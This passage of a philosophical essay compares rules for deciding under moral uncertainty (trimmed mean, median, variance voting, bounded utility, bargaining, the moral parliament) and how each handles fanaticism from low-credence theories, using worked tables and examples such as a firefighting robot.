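The highest-median rule is not k-fanatical for any k below 0.5. In the same example, if more than half of the credence is in theories that value A at 1 and B at 0, the median is 1 for A and 0 for B, whatever values the remaining theories assign.

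### Rescaling after trimming

Szabo and colleagues' definition of the trimmed mean needs a correction. The agent multiplies the remaining values by their original credences and adds them up, without scaling those credences up to sum to 1. In the robot example, this gives the left room a score of 0.99 × −1 = −0.99, but the 2023 preprint gives it −1, so they seem to have intended the agent to rescale.

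This makes no difference to the robot, which leaves out the same theory for both rooms. It can matter when the agent leaves out different amounts of credence for different options. The following case uses k = 0.1.

| | Credence | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory 1 | 80% | 10 | 9 |
| Theory 2 | 10% | 20 | 9.5 |
| Theory 3 | 10% | 0 | 9.6 |
| Sum without rescaling | | 8 | 8.15 |
| Average after rescaling | | 10 | 9.06 |

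For A, the agent leaves out Theories 2 and 3 and keeps 80 per cent of the credence. For B, she leaves out only Theory 3 and keeps 90 per cent, because the theory that gives B its lowest value has 80 per cent credence, which is too much to remove. Without rescaling, B scores higher only because it keeps more credence, even though theories with 90 per cent of the credence favour A.

Without rescaling, the result also depends on where we set the scale's zero. If we subtract 10 from every number in the table, A scores 0 and B scores −0.85, so A wins. Since the shift is the same for every theory and every option, it should not affect the decision.

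Rescaling solves this problem but leaves another, because the agent keeps or removes each theory as a whole. Suppose that k = 0.1 and that three theories with credences of 89, 9 and 2 per cent assign an option values of 1, 100 and 115. The agent removes the third theory but has to keep the second, since removing both would take out 11 per cent. The option scores 10.1. Now suppose that the second theory's evaluation rises from 100 to 120. This is now the highest evaluation, so the agent removes the second theory and keeps the third. The option's score falls to 3.5, even though the only change was an increase in one theory's evaluation of it.

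Baum and Slavkovik (2025), in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, list conditions that any method of combining moral values should meet. One of these, which they call Pareto, is that raising one value while leaving the others unchanged must never lower the overall result. The trimmed mean violates this condition here, and the agent may even choose an option that is worse on every theory. For example, a rival option with values of 0, 100 and 110 scores 9.2 and beats the option with values of 1, 120 and 115.

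The usual trimmed mean in statistics avoids both problems by cutting the same share of credence, k, from each end. If the cut falls partway through a theory's credence, the agent removes only part of it. Every option then loses 2k of the credence, so rescaling cannot change the ranking, and raising a value can never lower the score. With this version, A beats B in the table by 10 to 9.06, and the option with values of 1, 120 and 115 beats its rival by 2.4 to 1.25. The robot's scores also change gradually, although the robot still goes right once deontology's credence passes about 10.01 per cent.

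### A theory with 1 per cent credence

A rule can be free of fanaticism by this definition and still let a theory with very little credence determine some decisions. Under the highest median, a theory with more than half of the credence always determines the choice alone. When no theory has that much, one with little credence may supply the median evaluation.

| | Credence | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
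| Theory 1 | 49.5% | 100 | 99 |
| Theory 2 | 49.5% | 1 | 0 |
| Theory 3 | 1% | 2 | 50 |
| Median | | 2 | 50 |
| Expected choiceworthiness | | 50.0 | 49.5 |

Theories 1 and 2 both favour A, and together they have 99 per cent of the credence. But one rates both options so much higher than the other does that Theory 3's values fall between theirs and are the medians. Theory 3 favours B, so the agent chooses B, although she would choose A under MEC. The median rule is meant to limit the influence of low-credence theories, but here it lets one determine the choice.

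Theory 3 meets both conditions for a dominant subset, since the agent would choose A without it. Theory 1 assigns values twice as high, so enormous stakes do not explain Theory 3's control over the decision. This is therefore a different fault from the one the median was supposed to correct.

The trimmed mean has a similar weakness, even if the agent cuts exactly 10 per cent from each end.

| | Credence | A | B |
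|---|---|---|---|
| Theory 1 | 89% | 1 | 0 |
| Theory 2 | 10% | 1,000 | 999 |
| Theory 3 | 1% | 0 | 2,000 |
| Trimmed mean, k = 0.1 | | 1 | 12.5 |

For A, the top 10 per cent is all Theory 2, so the agent removes that theory entirely. For B, Theory 3 is at the top and takes up 1 of the 10 percentage points, so a tenth of Theory 2's weight stays in B's average, with a value of 999. Theory 3 is trimmed from that average, yet its presence makes the agent choose B, which is worse than A according to both other theories. Raising Theory 3's value for B from 2,000 to 2 billion would have no further effect. Trimming therefore limits how much higher stakes can increase a low-credence theory's influence, but the theory can still decide the choice when the others assign very different values to an option.

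The median example also shows that these rules need more information than MEC. Suppose we add 1,000 to both of Theory 3's values, which become 1,002 and 1,050. B is still better by 48 on Theory 3, so MEC gives the same verdict as before. But Theory 3 is now at the top of both lists, so the medians are 100 and 99, and the agent chooses A.

Under either of the new rules, the agent must therefore know how the theories' units compare and whether an option's overall level is higher on one theory than on another. For example, she must decide whether a deontological theory gives an act that breaks no rule a value of 0, or a positive value because it fulfils a duty. Assuming a fully shared scale settles this, but that assumption is much stronger than MEC needs, and it is hard to see how someone building a machine would justify a particular choice.

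### Variance voting meets the definition too

The definition also applies to variance voting, since it too turns values and credences into a ranking. Suppose there are two options and all the theories outside D favour A. After narrow normalisation, every theory that is not indifferent has a gap of 2 between the options. The other theories contribute 2(1 − k) in favour of A, and D can contribute at most 2k in favour of B. If k is below 0.5, A still wins, so D is not dominant. This one case proves that variance voting is not k-fanatical for any k below 0.5, the same result as for the highest median.

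Yet under variance voting, a theory with 3 per cent credence can outweigh one with 97 per cent if there are 10,001 options and one of them is an outlier according to the first theory. Both results are correct because a rule is k-fanatical only if a group of theories with credence k could overrule the others, whatever those others are. A single exception is enough for a rule to pass. The definition therefore identifies rules that are always vulnerable, such as MEC and maximin, but passing doesn't show that a rule is safe in any particular decision.

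The notion of dominance also has a gap, because it compares complete rankings and not just the best option. We can see this if we give the robot the option of staying in the hallway and doing nothing.

| | Utilitarianism (99%) | Deontology (1%) | Expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left room | −1 | −10,000 | −100.99 |
| Right room | −2 | −1,000 | −11.98 |
| Do nothing | −3 | −10,000 | −102.97 |

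Deontology still makes the robot go right under MEC. But deontology alone ranks going left and doing nothing as equally bad, whereas the combined ranking puts doing nothing last. Because the two rankings differ, deontology no longer counts as dominant, even though it still determines the choice. A definition that compared only the top options would avoid this problem.

A stricter standard would be that no group of theories with total credence k or less can overturn a choice on which all the other theories agree. The tables above show that the median and the trimmed mean fail this standard, and the example of the outlier among 10,001 options shows that variance voting fails it too.

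It may be more useful to ask what happens as a low-credence theory's stakes grow without limit. Under MEC, its influence also grows without limit. Under the corrected trimmed mean, a theory with credence below k can never push an option's score outside the range of the other theories' values. Under variance voting, the number of options and their weights limit the theory's influence. Like the formal definition, this test separates all three rules from MEC, but it also shows what limits the theory's influence under each.

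### Sensitivity to stakes

Trimming preserves differences in stakes between theories with substantial credence, whereas variance normalisation removes them. But trimming also makes the agent ignore high stakes when they come from a theory with low credence. Suppose Susan, a doctor, can give a whole vial of a drug to a human patient or split it between the patient and a chimpanzee. Under MEC, she should split it if her credence that chimpanzees count is above about 2 per cent. The threshold rises to 10 per cent under the trimmed mean with k = 0.1, and to 50 per cent under both the highest median and narrow variance voting.

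With a credence of 9 per cent, she would therefore let the chimpanzee die to gain one point of welfare for the human. This seems wrong, because 9 per cent is a serious possibility and the potential loss is almost 50 times the gain. Greaves and Ord think an honest enquirer should have at least 1 per cent credence in the Total View, so they would presumably make a similar objection to ignoring it.

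Szabo and colleagues' two alternatives to MEC give up some sensitivity to stakes so that views with little support cannot dominate. They do not deny that stakes differ. In a later paper, Szabo and Modgil give the example of torturing a terrorist to find a bomb, which may be an order of magnitude worse under an absolute prohibition than under consequentialism. The parameter k determines how much of this information about stakes the agent ignores, and the definition leaves its value open. Baum and Slavkovik argue that choosing an aggregation method is never a neutral technical step. This applies to k, since a designer who sets it at 0.1 has decided that a tenth of the population can be outvoted however strongly its moral view condemns an act.

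Ignoring a theory's extreme claims may protect an agent from error if the theory is probably false. But if a low credence reflects only how few people hold the theory, ignoring those claims removes the protection that a minority might get from caring much more about an issue than the majority does. Democracies often protect such minorities with rights, but neither trimming nor taking the median has an equivalent.

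In return, both rules avoid some of the main difficulties of variance voting. They score each option separately, so adding an option that the agent does not choose cannot change how she ranks the others. In Ecoffet and Lehman's trolley problem, adding the doomsday action would not change whether the agent flips the switch.

Trimming and taking the median can also handle infinite stakes, for which the variance is undefined. Under the trimmed mean with k = 0.1, Doug may lie to save ten lives even if he has 1 per cent credence that lying is absolutely wrong. Suppose he instead has 6 per cent credence in that theory and 6 per cent in one on which letting people die is absolutely wrong. MEC breaks down when such theories conflict, but the trimmed mean leaves out the first theory's infinite condemnation of lying and the second's infinite condemnation of not lying, so both options have finite scores.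 The problem returns if theories that together have more than 10 per cent of his credence infinitely condemn the same option.

#### Exaggerated evaluations

When the supporters of each theory supply its values, they may have a reason to exaggerate. *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (Feffer 2023) studies what happens when a system averages the moral preferences of two groups that can misreport them. Sometimes there is no stable outcome, in which each group settles on one report and has no reason to change it. Whenever there is one, the majority group gets its way. The paper discusses median-based methods as an alternative to averaging.

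The median helps because a group that already rates an option above its median cannot raise the median by exaggerating further. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute notes in a summary of the research that this robustness applies when preferences vary along one dimension. Choosing the option with the highest median leaves some room for tactics, because each option has its own median. A group that honestly rates a rival option slightly above its median can claim to find it terrible, which may lower the rival's median enough to change the choice.

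### Credences that depend on the option

Szabo and Modgil, who let an agent's credences vary from one option to another, leave for future research whether contextual factors might reduce or worsen the problem of fanaticism. Some of their results allow a partial answer for the trimmed mean and the median.

They prove that a decision rule can choose an option that is worse on every theory if two conditions hold. The first is that the context can change the credences for each option in any way. The second is that, for any two options A and B, if some theory values A more highly than some theory, possibly a different one, values B, then some credences for the two options make the rule prefer A.

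Szabo and Modgil show that MEC meets the second condition. The median meets it too, since we can give the first theory more than half the credence for A and the second theory more than half for B. Those theories' values are then the medians, and A wins. For the trimmed mean, we can give each theory enough credence that the agent trims all the others. So neither rule avoids the result they found for MEC.

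Adjusting credences can also undo the protection that trimming provides. Suppose the firefighting robot starts with 1 per cent credence in deontology and uses k = 0.05, but smoke makes its utilitarian estimate for the left room unreliable. Following Szabo and Modgil, it multiplies its credence in utilitarianism by 0.1 for that room and rescales. Its credence in deontology for the left room rises to about 9.2 per cent, so it no longer leaves deontology out, and the room scores about −918. For the right room, its credence in deontology is still 1 per cent, so it ignores deontology and the room scores −2. The robot goes right, although 99 per cent of its original credence favoured the left room.

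Szabo and Modgil also describe a more cautious adjustment, which takes the smaller of a theory's original credence and its reliability in that context, then rescales. If utilitarianism's reliability for the left room is 0.1, its credence falls from 0.99 to 0.1, and after rescaling deontology again has about 9 per cent. A robot that used either method with k = 0.1 would still leave out deontology and go left. The designer therefore has to set k to suit the adjusted credences, which may not be known until the robot reaches the fire.

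## Comparing other remedies

Most other remedies for fanaticism come from the study of factual uncertainty or group decisions. Some keep the weighted sum in MEC but change the numbers in it or leave out certain theories. Others let a single theory decide, or treat the theories as parties who bargain. An agent can also accept that MEC is fanatical and follow it anyway.

### Bounded utility

Baker considers an agent who converts choiceworthiness into utility before she weights it by her credences. Utility in this sense includes her attitude to risk. Each further unit of choiceworthiness adds less utility than the one before, and the total never passes a fixed ceiling. Baker's example is the function

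U(x) = 100 × tanh(x/100)

where tanh, the hyperbolic tangent, rises smoothly from −1 to 1. Utility therefore stays between −100 and 100. Small values hardly change, since U(10) is 9.97, but 1,000,000 becomes 100.

In Baker's earlier case, a moderate theory valued two options at 10 and 5. A fanatical theory, held with a credence of 10 in a million, valued them at 5 and 1,000,000, so MEC favoured the second option. When choiceworthiness is converted to utility, the expected utilities are 9.97 for the first option and 5.00 for the second, so the agent follows the moderate theory. She would do the same if the fanatical theory's stakes were infinite, because infinite choiceworthiness also converts to a utility of 100.

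The ceiling can also remove differences in stakes that ought to matter. In another of Baker's cases, the agent has a credence of 0.49 in Theory 1 and 0.51 in Theory 2. The first option is worth 100,000 on Theory 1 and nothing on Theory 2, while the second is worth nothing on Theory 1 and 10,000 on Theory 2. Intuitively, she should choose the first, which has an expected choiceworthiness of 49,000 against 5,100. But 10,000 and 100,000 both convert to a utility of almost exactly 100, so the options have expected utilities of about 49 and 51, and she chooses the second.

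She could raise the ceiling. If we replace both 100s in the formula with 100,000, the first option wins by about 37,300 to 5,100, and she still resists the fanatical theory in the earlier case. But a theory with credence p can now contribute up to 100,000p. If her credence in the fanatical theory were 1 in 10,000, it would win by about 15 to 10. Baker objects that any ceiling will obscure large differences between theories whose stakes are close to it.

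The method also requires a zero point for each theory. Suppose we add 1,000 to both of the moderate theory's values, making them 1,010 and 1,005. This changes nothing under MEC, but both values now convert to almost exactly 100, so the gap between them nearly disappears. The fanatical theory then determines the choice again. Like the median, bounded utility requires comparing overall levels across theories as well as units.

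A further problem is that the function makes the agent risk-seeking about moral wrongs, because it flattens out at −100. Suppose she has equal credence in two theories. Option A is worth −100 on both theories, while option B is worth 0 on one and −1,000 on the other. Their expected utilities are about −76 and −50, so she chooses B, accepting an even chance of doing something ten times as bad to avoid a lesser wrong that is certain.

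Someone might instead argue that every moral theory worth considering is bounded. Baker replies that theories such as the Total View are unbounded, because each additional happy person adds as much value as the last. Baker cites Bradley Monton's remark that one can always imagine more orphans who would benefit from a decision, and that their wellbeing matters as much as that of the orphans already counted. To avoid fanaticism this way, the agent would need zero credence in every unbounded theory, and even a good argument for bounded value would not justify that.

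In Lara Buchak's theory of risk, the agent adjusts the probabilities instead of the values. If she squares the probability of doing better than the worst outcome, a coin toss for 10 or nothing is worth 2.5 to her instead of 5. Squaring also reduces a credence of 10 in a million in the fanatical theory to 1 in 10 billion, so she follows the moderate theory. But if we raise the fanatical theory's value of 1,000,000 to 100 billion, the option it ranks highest wins by about 15 to 10. Baker concludes that this approach only postpones fanaticism unless it reduces small enough probabilities to zero.

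Makins, in *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty*, suggests evaluating options by how much the agent would desire them if a theory were true, instead of by how much value the theory assigns to them. Makins offers this as a solution both to the problem of intertheoretic comparisons and to "swamping", where a high-stakes theory dominates the decision. An extreme theory would then have extreme influence only if the agent would care to an extreme degree, supposing it were true. This seems psychologically realistic, but it may be too lenient towards someone who would not much mind doing wrong.

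### Leaving theories out

An agent could set a threshold, such as one in a million, and ignore every theory in which she has less credence. A theory below the threshold then has no influence, even if its stakes are infinite.

It is hard to justify any particular threshold. In Baker's case, a threshold of 9 in a million still lets the fanatical theory determine the choice, while a threshold of 11 in a million excludes it. The result also depends on how the agent divides up her theories. If the threshold is 1 per cent and she has 5 per cent credence in deontology, she will take deontology into account if she lists it as one theory but ignore it if she lists it as ten versions with 0.5 per cent credence each.

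Baker cites three objections to ignoring small probabilities in general. Yoaav Isaacs pointed out in 2016 that an agent who does this treats some terrible gambles as certain gains. If a gamble almost always pays a penny but carries a tiny probability of doom, the agent values it as a free penny. The moral equivalent is an act that is slightly good on nearly all theories but monstrous on one whose probability is just below the threshold.

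Petra Kosonen argued in 2022 that an agent who ignores theories below a probability threshold must either violate dominance reasoning or be open to money pumps. If two options are equally good on every theory above the threshold but one is worse on a theory below it, the agent violates dominance by being indifferent between them, although nothing counts in favour of the worse one. She could use the ignored theories to break ties, but then adding a benefit of one penny to the worse option would make her choose it. Pietro Cibinel argued in 2023 that ignoring small probabilities either fails to prevent fanaticism or leads to circular preferences.

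Knowledge-First Decision Theory instead has the agent leave out only the possibilities she knows to be false. Baker objects that nobody knows absolutism to be false, and the same objection applies to amplified theories and to longtermism, roughly the view that many present choices matter enormously because of their effects on countless future people.

Baker supports the claim about amplified theories with the epistemological principle that knowledge needs a margin for error. Suppose someone glances into a hall that contains exactly fifty people and judges that there are at least fifty. She does not know this, because she could easily have made the same judgement if there had been forty-nine. Now suppose amplifying a theory by a factor of k or more makes it fanatical. Someone who judges the k-fold version false because it is fanatical could easily have made the same judgement about a version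 amplified by slightly less, which is not fanatical. So she does not know that the k-fold version is false for that reason.

This argument works for amplifications near the boundary, but the agent could still know that much larger ones are false. In the earlier series of amplified rivals, the versions up to a thousandfold did not outweigh the theory she favoured, but they did once the ten-thousandfold version was added. Her choice therefore depends on whether she knows that the ten-thousandfold version is false, and it is hard to see how she could tell.

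### My Favourite Theory

My Favourite Theory is the rule of following the moral theory in which one has the most credence. Edward Gracely proposed a version of it in 1996, and Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman defended it in 2014. The rule does not require comparing values across theories, and other theories cannot gain influence by assigning higher stakes to a choice.

*The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) compares it with other rules in the case of Kira, who is choosing dinner. The table shows which dishes are permissible on each of four views.

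| | Only humans count (40%) | Vertebrates count (30%) | All animals count (10%) | Pork is forbidden (20%) | Credence that it is permissible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pork pie | Yes | No | No | No | 40% |
| Linguine with clams | No | Yes | No | Yes | 50% |
| Lentil curry | No | No | Yes | Yes | 30% |

My Favourite Theory selects the pork pie. A related rule, My Favourite Option, selects the dish most likely to be permissible, which is the linguine. Newberry and Ord think MEC would plausibly select the curry. If only humans count, the curry is just a slightly less enjoyable meal, whereas the other dishes involve serious wrongs on some of the other views. Neither simpler rule can take account of this difference in stakes.

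My Favourite Theory can also require an agent to follow an improbable theory. Newberry and Ord describe an agent with 90 per cent credence in utilitarianism and 10 per cent in ethical egoism, the view that people should pursue only their own interests. If she divides utilitarianism into ten equally likely versions, each has 9 per cent, and egoism becomes her favourite theory. She may then have to do something she is 90 per cent sure is wrong. Gustafsson and Torpman proposed a way of counting theories to avoid this, but Newberry and Ord report that it has other problems. My Favourite Option avoids the original problem when the versions of utilitarianism recommend the same option.

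Gustafsson later found a more serious problem, similar to the one the three offers raised for narrow variance voting. The rule can prescribe a series of choices with a lower expected value on every theory than the opposite choices. We can construct a simple case in which she has equal credence in two theories and will soon read one of two essays. One essay would raise her credence in Theory 1 to 60 per cent, and the other would do the same for Theory 2. After either essay, she will receive an offer worth 1 on her new favourite theory and −10 on the other.

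Under My Favourite Theory, she should accept whichever offer she gets. But if Theory 1 is true, there is a 60 per cent chance that she will read the essay supporting it and a 40 per cent chance that she will read the other. The expected value of accepting is 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 10 = −3.4, and it is the same if Theory 2 is true. Refusing both offers is worth 0 on either theory, so before she reads an essay, both theories rank following her favourite theory below refusing.

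### Bargaining

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, treat the theories as parties to a negotiation. They use a solution from the mathematician John Nash, which should not be confused with the Nash voting that Ecoffet and Lehman tested. The agent chooses the option or lottery with the highest value of

(u₁ − d₁)^p₁ × (u₂ − d₂)^p₂ × ...

Here uᵢ is the option's choiceworthiness according to theory i, and pᵢ is the agent's credence in that theory. The disagreement point, dᵢ, is the choiceworthiness, according to theory i, of what happens if negotiations fail. The agent considers only options that are at least as good as the disagreement point according to every theory.

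The solution tends to favour compromises. Suppose three options are worth (1, 0), (0.7, 0.7) and (0, 1) on two theories, and the disagreement point is (0, 0). The agent chooses the middle option if its credence in the first theory is between 0.3 and 0.7. If the middle option is unavailable, the solution is a lottery between the other two, in which the best option on each theory has a probability equal to the agent's credence in that theory.

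Exaggerating a theory's stakes does not change the outcome, so the difference in units that drives fanaticism under MEC has no effect here. If we multiply a theory's values by 1,000, every option's product rises by the same factor and the ranking stays the same. In the two-option lottery, a theory with 1 per cent credence has a 1 per cent chance of deciding the choice, whatever its stakes.

#### When an improbable theory wins

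Greaves and Cotton-Barratt nevertheless find that Nash bargaining is not completely immune to fanaticism. A theory with credence p gets its favourite of two options for certain when

p / (1 − p) > (g / L) × (M / G)

In the left-hand fraction of the product, g and L refer to the more probable theory. For that theory, g is the value lost by choosing the improbable theory's top option instead of its own, and L is how much better the former still is than the disagreement point. For the improbable theory, G is the difference in value between the two options, and M is how much better its top option is than the disagreement point.

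Suppose p is 1 per cent, g is 1, L is 1,000, G is 1 and M is 2. The left-hand side is about 0.010 and the right-hand side is 0.002, so the improbable theory wins. The rival theory has a weak bargaining position because it would lose so much if negotiations broke down. This differs from ordinary fanaticism, because multiplying the improbable theory's values by any number leaves M/G unchanged. But an agent who dislikes having a theory with 1 per cent credence determine the choice may find the result just as objectionable.

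How often this happens depends on the disagreement point, and no choice is clearly right. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest three candidates for it, which are doing nothing, combining the worst available result for each theory, and picking a theory at random in proportion to credence and following it.

The disagreement point can also make an irrelevant option matter. In one example, Abdullah has equal credence in two versions of utilitarianism and is choosing between four grant applications.

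| | All sentient animals count | Only humans count |
|---|---|---|
| Cash transfers to poor communities | 10 | 10 |
| Leaflets promoting veganism | 20 | 0 |
| Eradicating a disease | 15 | 9 |
| Painful experiments on rats | −50 | 0 |

The rat experiments are no better than any other project on either theory, so they should not affect Abdullah's choice. Without them, the worst results are 10 and 0, and eradicating the disease has the highest product of gains, at 5 × 9 = 45. (With equal credences, we can leave out the exponents.) Including the rat experiments lowers the first of these worst results to −50. The product is then 60 × 10 = 600 for cash transfers and 65 × 9 = 585 for eradicating the disease, so Abdullah switches to cash transfers.

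Greaves and Cotton-Barratt avoid this by ignoring options that are worse than another on some theory and no better on any. They note that variance normalisation could use the same filter. But the filter fails if Abdullah has even 0.1 per cent credence in a third theory that favours the rat experiments and ranks the other projects equally. He must then consider the experiments, and the solution is a 99.9 per cent chance of cash transfers and a 0.1 per cent chance of rat experiments. The third theory has changed his choice between two projects it ranks equally, much as a tiny credence in a theory favouring doomsday did in the trolley problem.

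#### Separate or combined decisions

Another difficulty is that the result depends on which decisions the agent considers together. Jenny faces two decisions. In the first, she can kill one person or let two die. In the second, she can give $1 million to prevent human extinction or to support homeless people. She has equal credence in total utilitarianism and common-sense morality. Each pair below gives an option's value on total utilitarianism, then its value on common-sense morality.

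| | Kill one | Let two die |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent extinction | (10, −10) | (9, 9) |
| Support homeless people | (−9, −9) | (−10, 10) |

If Jenny treats this as one decision, she lets two people die and gives the money to prevent extinction. This compromise follows each theory on the issue that matters more under that theory. If she treats it as two decisions, she tosses a coin for each. She then has a 25 per cent chance of killing someone and supporting homeless people, an outcome far worse on both theories than the compromise.

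In *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025) reply that an agent's options are the plans she can decide on now. Jenny can easily decide on both matters at once, so she should treat them as one decision. This seems right for Jenny, but it would not help an agent who does not yet know what choices she will face, such as someone who receives a series of unexpected offers.

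Greaves and Cotton-Barratt also doubt that Nash bargaining captures the appeal of compromise. Many people who are torn between two causes want to split their donation. Nash bargaining can support a split, but if value rises in proportion to spending, a suitably weighted coin toss for the whole sum is equally good by its standard. Few of these people would be happy with that. The 2019 draft tentatively concluded that bargaining is inferior to at least one version of MEC. The published paper, as Kaczmarek and colleagues quote it, says bargaining is neither obviously superior nor clearly inferior.

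#### A moral marketplace

Kaczmarek and colleagues propose their own version, which develops an idea from Happier Lives Institute's *Wheeling and dealing*. The agent divides her resources among moral theories in proportion to her credence in each, and the theories are treated as parties that can spend their shares or trade. The disagreement point is what would happen without trade. In their example, a donor is almost certain that she should give to a malaria charity, but has a slight credence in a religion on which saving a soul is astronomically better than saving a life. If her credence in the religion were 0.1 per cent, she would give it 0.1 per cent of the money, however much a soul was worth.

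A donor can avoid waste by treating moral theories as parties that can trade. Suppose the donor has equal credence in total utilitarianism, which favours funding fertility treatment, and anti-natalism, which favours funding contraception. If the donor spends half the budget on each, the effects cancel out. Funding malaria nets is better than nothing under both theories, so under a trade the donor spends the whole budget on nets.

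Choices that the agent cannot divide are harder. Kaczmarek and colleagues consider someone with 10 per cent credence in a theory that requires pushing a man in front of a trolley to save two people, and 90 per cent in one that forbids it. The theories have nothing to trade. One version of the proposal holds a lottery weighted by credence, which leaves a 10 per cent chance that the agent pushes the man. Kaczmarek and colleagues disagree about whether this is acceptable. In the other version, the theories bargain as if there will be a lottery, but the agent then takes the most probable action. This removes the randomness, but when the theories cannot agree on a choice between two options, the agent takes the one with more credence behind it, regardless of the stakes.

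### The moral parliament

Newberry and Ord develop Nick Bostrom's 2006 suggestion that the agent imagine a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to her credence in it. The delegates negotiate, trade votes on different issues and propose compromises before they vote. They expect the winner to be chosen by a lottery in which each option's chance equals its share of the votes, so even a large majority has a reason to make concessions to a small minority. In fact, the agent chooses the option with the most votes. Newberry and Ord acknowledge that real politicians would see through this deception, but the agent can imagine delegates who do not.

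Raising a theory's stakes does not give it more delegates. Delegates who treat every issue as critical have no votes to trade, so they gain no influence overall. Delegates who care much more about some issues than others can concede the minor ones in return for support on the major ones. In Kira's case, delegates for three of the four views strongly oppose the pork pie, and nobody strongly opposes the curry, so Newberry and Ord expect the parliament to choose the curry.

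This sensitivity to stakes depends on the delegates having something to trade. If the only issue is whether Susan should split the drug, the 9 per cent of delegates who think chimpanzees count morally have nothing to offer the other 91 per cent, so the majority lets the chimpanzee die.

The parliament's preferences can also be circular, as Jason's were when he compared the job applicants in pairs. If the parliament votes on each choice separately, it can then make a series of choices that is worse on every theory than another series. Considering every future choice in a single session would prevent this, but Newberry and Ord recognise that nobody could work out the result. Even for one decision, the agent has to guess what the imaginary delegates would negotiate, so two people with the same credences could easily reach different verdicts.

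### Accepting fanaticism

One argument for accepting fanaticism is that it is hard to avoid. Newberry and Ord cite a result from Nick Beckstead's 2013 thesis, which Beckstead and Teruji Thomas developed in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* (2023). Suppose an agent is certain to receive a modest good and can make a series of exchanges. Each exchange makes the good a thousand times as large and reduces her chance of receiving it to 99 per cent of what it was. Each looks attractive, but after 2,000 exchanges her chance of receiving anything is about one in 540 million.

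If she thinks each exchange is an improvement and her preferences are transitive, she must prefer the final gamble to the modest good she started with. This is the reckless response, which amounts to fanaticism. The timid response is to refuse one of the exchanges, no matter how much larger the prize is. The only other response is to give up transitivity.

Each remedy has one of these drawbacks when applied to such gambles. Bounded utility is timid. On Baker's function, a certain 500 has a utility of 99.99, while a 99 per cent chance of a larger amount can never have a utility above 99. The agent would therefore keep the 500 rather than accept a 1 per cent risk of getting nothing, however large the prize. The parliament avoids timidity and recklessness by giving up transitivity across choices, which Newberry and Ord consider almost necessary for avoiding fanaticism.

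Hayden Wilkinson argues in *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022) that the alternatives to fanaticism are worse. For example, an agent who avoids fanaticism must, he claims, let her ranking of gambles depend on remote events she cannot affect, such as what happened in ancient Egypt. Jeffrey Sanford Russell replies in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism* (2023) that some of Wilkinson's arguments rest on general principles that are inconsistent with fanaticism, although restricted versions of them may survive.

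These arguments concern the probabilities of outcomes whose values are on a single scale. They extend to moral theories that share a scale, because the agent can make the same exchanges using credences instead of probabilities. They are weaker when the theories are incomparable, because no fact determines whether a prize according to one theory is a thousand times as large as a prize according to another.

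Baker also describes what accepting fanaticism would involve. The agent would have to make research into high-stakes theories a top priority, moving from philosophy into comparative religion and mysticism in search of ever larger infinities, and then live by whichever theory dominated the calculation. Baker thinks this gives rival rules a considerable advantage over MEC, but does not treat it as a proof that MEC is false.

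### The regress

An agent who rejects fanaticism may still doubt that she is right to. Baker considers an agent who is unsure whether to maximise expected choiceworthiness or expected utility with a ceiling. If she treats this uncertainty as MEC treats uncertainty about moral theories, she weights each rule's score for an option by her credence in the rule.

In the case with the moderate and fanatical theories, the options score 10 and 15 under MEC, and 9.97 and 5 under bounded utility. The gaps are almost equal, so the agent follows the rule with more credence. But if we raise the value that the fanatical theory assigns to its top option, the gap under MEC grows while the gap under bounded utility stays about the same. The table shows the credence in MEC above which the agent follows the fanatical theory.

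| Value of the fanatical theory's favourite option | Gap under MEC | Gap under bounded utility | Break-even credence in MEC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 5 | 4.97 | 49.8% |
| 1 billion | 9,995 | 4.97 | 0.05% |
| 1 trillion | About 10 million | 4.97 | 0.00005% |
| Infinite | Infinite | 4.97 | 0% |

So a tiny credence in MEC can bring back the fanaticism that the agent adopted bounded utility to prevent. Baker does not conclude that the agent should follow the fanatical theory, because philosophers have no accepted rule for this kind of uncertainty. The calculation also assumes that the two rules' scores share a unit. If the agent normalised the scores over these two options, the rule she had more credence in would always determine her choice. But she might be unsure whether to normalise at this level, and could then face the same problem one level higher.

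A defender of fanaticism can make a similar argument by comparing options in pairs. Suppose the agent thinks value is as likely to have an upper limit as not. Option A provides a modest good if there is a limit. If there is no limit, option B provides a far greater good, and option C provides a tiny chance of an infinite good. B seems better than A. C is better than B for anyone who maximises expected value when value is unlimited. If preferences are transitive, C is therefore better than A. The argument still seems to work if the agent has little credence in unlimited value, because we can make B's finite payoff as large as necessary.

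Both comparisons are open to doubt. Preferring B to A requires a common scale for the limited and unlimited views. Preferring C to B assumes that the agent should maximise expected value if value is unlimited, but she could accept unlimited value and still ignore minute probabilities. To persuade someone who is unsure about this, the defender has to treat ignoring small probabilities and maximising expected value as rival theories with comparable stakes, which is the assumption that started the regress.

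Baker suggests avoiding the problem by denying that any higher-order rule exists. On this view, which Baker calls hard externalism about decision theory, an agent who is unsure which decision theory is true ought to follow the true one. If bounded utility is correct, her doubts about it do not change what she ought to do. This defends bounded utility only if the same non-fanatical decision theory governs both factual and moral uncertainty, and the "ought" of moral uncertainty is an "ought" of practical rationality.

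This stops the regress, but it means that the agent's doubts about morality affect what she ought to do while her doubts about how to handle them do not. Philosophers such as Brian Weatherson and Elizabeth Harman would ask why she should not follow the true moral theory as well, in which case she would not need MEC or any of its rivals. Baker leaves open whether the difference is defensible. It may be, since every procedure has to stop somewhere, but someone who stops at MEC can give the same defence. The regress therefore shows that an agent who also weighs rules by their stakes cannot escape fanaticism merely by giving a non-fanatical rule most of her credence, but it does not show that fanaticism is correct.

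### The rules compared

The table covers theories with finite values on interval scales and assumes that the agent's credences do not depend on the option. "Units" means that the agent must compare the sizes of value differences across theories. "Levels" means that she must also compare how good an option is overall across theories. "Relative" sensitivity means that a theory has more influence when more is at stake by its own standard, but does not gain influence from having higher stakes than another theory.

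| Rule | Effect of enormous stakes on a low-credence theory's influence | Sensitivity to stakes | Can adding an unchosen option change the choice? | Common scale needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEC | Grows without limit | Full | No | Units |
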